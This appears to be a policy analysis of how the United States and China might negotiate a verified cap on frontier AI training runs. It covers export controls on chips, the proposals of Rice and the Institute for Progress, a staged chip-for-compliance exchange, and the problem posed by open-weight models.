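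Among companies, inspection has come before any deal. Meta took part in METR's pilot about six months before Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He might therefore let an evaluator confirm the size of Meta's training runs even while refusing to limit them. Other companies would then know how far ahead Meta was getting and could decide whether to slow down without it.

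## The United States and China

AI companies have let outsiders inspect them before agreeing on any limit, but the United States and China have neither inspections nor a limit. President Trump refuses to slow American AI because he thinks China would catch up, while Chinese officials accuse the United States of suppressing their country's technology. Each country therefore sees the other as a possible holdout.

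### What China objects to

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that the Chinese government had dismissed such calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance.

Amodei wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, which gave Chinese officials grounds to suspect that the slowdown was a way to make AI safer while keeping China behind. Guo criticized that hostility but did not rule out a limit that holds both countries to the same level.

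China's stated interests are development and access to technology. In July, President Xi Jinping warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and offered to help developing countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also urged countries to use open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that China wants the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance. When the United States tightened its chip controls in November, China's commerce ministry promised to defend the country's "sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

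A freeze at each country's current level would conflict with these aims because it would keep China second. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than the United States and Britain in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and gave notice 12 years later that it was leaving. China would probably find it easier to accept the same cap for both countries, especially if it helped to write the rules.

### Why Trump refuses

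Trump says that the United States is ahead of China in AI, that he wants to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to NPR, he wrote on his social media platform that China was the only country happy about fears of AI going rogue. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

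This is an objection to slowing down alone, and a joint limit with reliable inspection would answer it. But inspection wouldn't answer Trump's second objection. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. In the same speech, he called it "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management.

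American policy could shift in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But leading Democrats also want stricter chip controls, so the new Congress may be more willing to limit AI and less willing to offer China chips in return.

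### One dialogue with two names

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start government talks on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that Bessent particularly wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, shortly before Xi visited Washington. At that summit, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to hold the next exchange by November.

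The White House calls the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and says both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China calls them the China-US AI Dialogue. Its foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not confirm that Xi had agreed to the term. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House hadn't said when the two countries' communication channel for AI incidents would open, which incidents would justify its use or what each side would have to share.

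In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in October that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Each country could later use its domestic reporting system for large training runs as well.

Some people on the Chinese side want firm obligations. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state media, cited a person involved in the negotiations in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* and listed three topics for the November talks: a shared definition of major risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for China and other countries. The reporting rules would set deadlines and consequences for failing to report.

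On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. They scheduled the next round for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen between those dates. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Both leaders planned to attend the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the countries' trade truce runs until 10 January.

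Observers in both countries expect little more. Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, called Shenzhen the friendliest Trump-Xi meeting of the year but said it would not change the American choice to compete (*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, The Straits Times). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times).

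### Rice's freeze and the Institute for Progress's guidelines

In September Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, made a much more ambitious proposal. She wants the two governments to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models, to last until both can ensure that leading AI will not overtake human control. She argued that Americans have more in common with people in China than with AI agents that might control them all.

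Her proposal answers Trump's first objection, since Chinese developers would have to stop too. But it would preserve the American lead, and China would have to trust that the United States wouldn't prolong the freeze for that reason. Either government could keep the freeze in place by saying it wasn't yet satisfied.

A freeze on all new models would also be hard to inspect. Amodei says any agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that cheating "would not be militarily existential". Rice's freeze would have to meet the first condition, because a hidden run could give the cheater a model nobody else had. A cap on only the largest runs might meet the second, and inspectors could check it sooner than a freeze.

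The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends more modest steps. The United States would use the dialogue to write guidelines with China for managing rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways to verify compliance. At home, a government-industry consortium would build verification devices and one fully verifiable data centre. American intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign computing without permission.

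IFP wants governments to decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous, but it doesn't recommend a slowdown now. If developers crossed one of those thresholds, governments would encourage them to move chips and staff to safety work or to practical uses of existing models. As with other if-then commitments, even a government that doubts the danger could accept this. China has less reason to help with the preparation, though, because IFP also wants the United States to tighten its chip controls and extend its lead.

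### The gap and the chips behind it

IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and that American models are about eight months ahead, which is within Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months. In the earlier example of a leader and a follower, a tenfold gap in computation took 20 months to close. Chinese models trail by less than that, partly because their developers train them on the outputs of American models (distillation).

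The American advantage in making chips is much larger, at 50 to 100 times. China reduces it by buying licensed chips, smuggling others, having chips made abroad through intermediaries and renting computing power in other countries. According to IFP, the White House says the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained China's best current model on Nvidia chips rented in Thailand.

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, which is less powerful than the company's best chip. By 11 May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. If each were as fast as an H100, the approved chips could together complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two weeks.

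The United States tightened its controls in November with a new rule on rented computing from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With 750 chips, a company could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days but would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶.

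Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule may be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to say it did not regulate the service of providing computing power, and had supported a bill to give it the authority to do so.

In early December, Congress was considering adding further restrictions to the annual defence bill. Three of the proposals would affect the bargaining with China in different ways.

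| Bill | What it would do | Effect on bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and remote access to them | The president could not offer these chips without a new law |
| Chip Security Act | Require AI chips to verify their location | Inspectors might use the same technology |
| MATCH Act | Give allies 150 days, or up to 240, to match American controls on chipmaking machines, with American restrictions to follow if they don't | China would depend on foreign chips for longer |

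The head of an advocacy group told Marketplace there was up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of such measures would pass (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). The Netherlands, a US ally and home of the chip-machine maker ASML, is trying to block the MATCH Act, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*.

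### Leverage or payment?

IFP argues that stricter controls would give the United States more time and a stronger position in negotiations. It thinks they could raise the American computing advantage to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. Preventing distillation might add another seven months, and in the best case the lead could exceed two years. A six-month pause would use up most of an eight-month lead, but a country with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead.

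But a longer lead makes AI safer only if American developers use the extra time for safety. Trump wants to keep the lead, and the controls don't require any company to slow down. As in Gan's game, a longer lead could also make a joint pause less stable, because the weaker country would have less to lose by cheating.

The opposing argument is that the controls convince China that any limit is meant to contain it. Guo said the November rule "unreasonably suppresses the development of China's high-tech industries", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. He also said it went against understandings between the two countries. Chen Hong of East China Normal University called American policy "technological containment". The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule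 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Xi nevertheless greeted Trump warmly, and the two promised more cooperation on AI. The controls evidently haven't stopped the talks. An economist quoted by The Straits Times thinks China badly wants to prevent further restrictions, so the controls may even have encouraged Xi to preserve his relationship with Trump. But China gives up much less by agreeing to talk than by agreeing to a limit, so Xi's welcome doesn't show that pressure would get China to accept a limit.

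If China wants relief from export controls, the United States could offer it easier access to chips in return for joining a limit. Bessent doubts that China wants the chips already on offer, because Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to develop their own. China might be more interested in better chips or chipmaking machines, but the machines would let it keep making chips for years after it left an agreement. ASML's finance chief argues that tighter controls would speed up China's work on competing machines. If he is right, any offer of foreign technology will appeal less to China the longer the United States waits to make it.

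Rented computing power might be the safest incentive to offer China, because a data centre in a third country can cut off a customer immediately, while the United States can't recall a chip it has shipped. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), officials will decide licences under the new rule case by case. They could therefore approve access for particular Chinese companies at sites that inspectors already monitor, unless Congress passes the permanent ban.

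Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that the two governments discuss chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. That is sensible at the start, but if access to chips is to be offered in exchange for accepting a limit, negotiators will eventually have to discuss chips and the limit together.

### A possible exchange in four stages

Neither government has proposed the following exchange. Suppose that the largest American run used 10²⁷ FLOP, China is eight months behind, and inspectors would take three months to notice a breach. The table shows what each side could lose at each stage if the other stopped cooperating.

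| Stage | What the United States could lose if China stopped | What China could lose if the United States stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Both declare their large data centres and training runs | Little, because much of this is already public | Secrecy about its chips, including smuggled ones |
| 2. Both open some sites to inspectors | Some secrecy about more advanced methods | Secrecy about where its computing power is and how much it has |
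| 3. Both accept a level cap of 10²⁷ FLOP | Its lead, and up to three months more | Little at first, then its chance to move ahead |
| 4. China gets more access to chips | Any chips already delivered | The payment for everything it had done |

China takes the greater risk in the first stage because a truthful declaration would include smuggled chips and help the United States find out how they reached China. China would probably want a promise that the United States would not punish the suppliers or users of declared chips.

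In the second stage, opening the same number of sites would expose a larger share of one country's computing power than the other's. Suppose the United States had 100 large sites and China had ten of the same size. If each opened five, inspectors would see half of China's computing power but a twentieth of America's. The two countries could open equal shares instead, starting with commercial sites that do no military work.

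The United States takes the greater risk in the third stage. American developers would have to stop increasing the size of their training runs at once, while Chinese developers could keep increasing theirs for eight months before they reached the cap. If China then broke the cap and the United States took three months to notice, the United States would have gone from eight months ahead to three months behind. A higher cap would preserve the American lead for longer, but it would also allow larger runs.

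Chip deliveries in the fourth stage would make a breach easier. With all 880,000 chips approved by May, China could complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times the cap, in just over four months. With 100,000, it would need more than three years. The United States would therefore want to deliver the chips in instalments and check compliance after each one.

If the United States delivers chips in a fixed number of instalments, China will have a reason to cheat near the end, and the whole exchange could fail as a result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five instalments, each worth 2 to China, and that China loses 1.2 by keeping the cap after each delivery. Cheating after the first would save China 1.2 but forfeit four future gains of 0.8 (2 minus 1.2), or 3.2 in total, so it would comply. After the fourth, it would forfeit only 0.8, so it would cheat. The United States would foresee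 this and withhold the fourth delivery, which would give China a reason to cheat after the third, and so on back to the start. An exchange with no fixed end avoids this problem, and China would keep wanting new chips because they soon become outdated.

China also has reason to doubt that it would receive anything in return for accepting the cap. A later president could revoke the licences, and Congress could ban the sales. To reduce that risk, the United States could let Chinese companies rent a limited number of chips as soon as inspectors entered the first Chinese sites. China would then receive part of the benefit before it accepted the cap, and the United States could still end the access if China stopped cooperating.

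### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models could undermine the exchange even if both countries kept to it. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters, run it and train it further, and nobody can recall the copies. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, listed open-source risks among the subjects for the September talks.

A developer in a third country could train a model above the cap and publish it, making it available to every other holdout. A holdout with 1,000 H100s would need 32 years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but it could instead download the published model and add another 10²³ FLOP of training in about 28 hours. Chip controls would do little to stop holdouts from doing this.

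The two countries would therefore need to limit both the training and the release of models, as Rice's freeze would. China would find this difficult, because Xi has presented open-source AI as a way for developing countries to avoid depending on expensive foreign systems. The two countries could compromise by allowing open release below a lower threshold and letting other countries use more capable models through monitored data centres.

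Open models can also help recruit other states. A government that can download a good model has less reason to pay for its own large training run, so the United States and China could offer models below the lower threshold to countries that joined. They would have to test each model before releasing it, because they could not withdraw it later. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) proposes that the US-China AI dialogue next consider what developers must do before they release a system.
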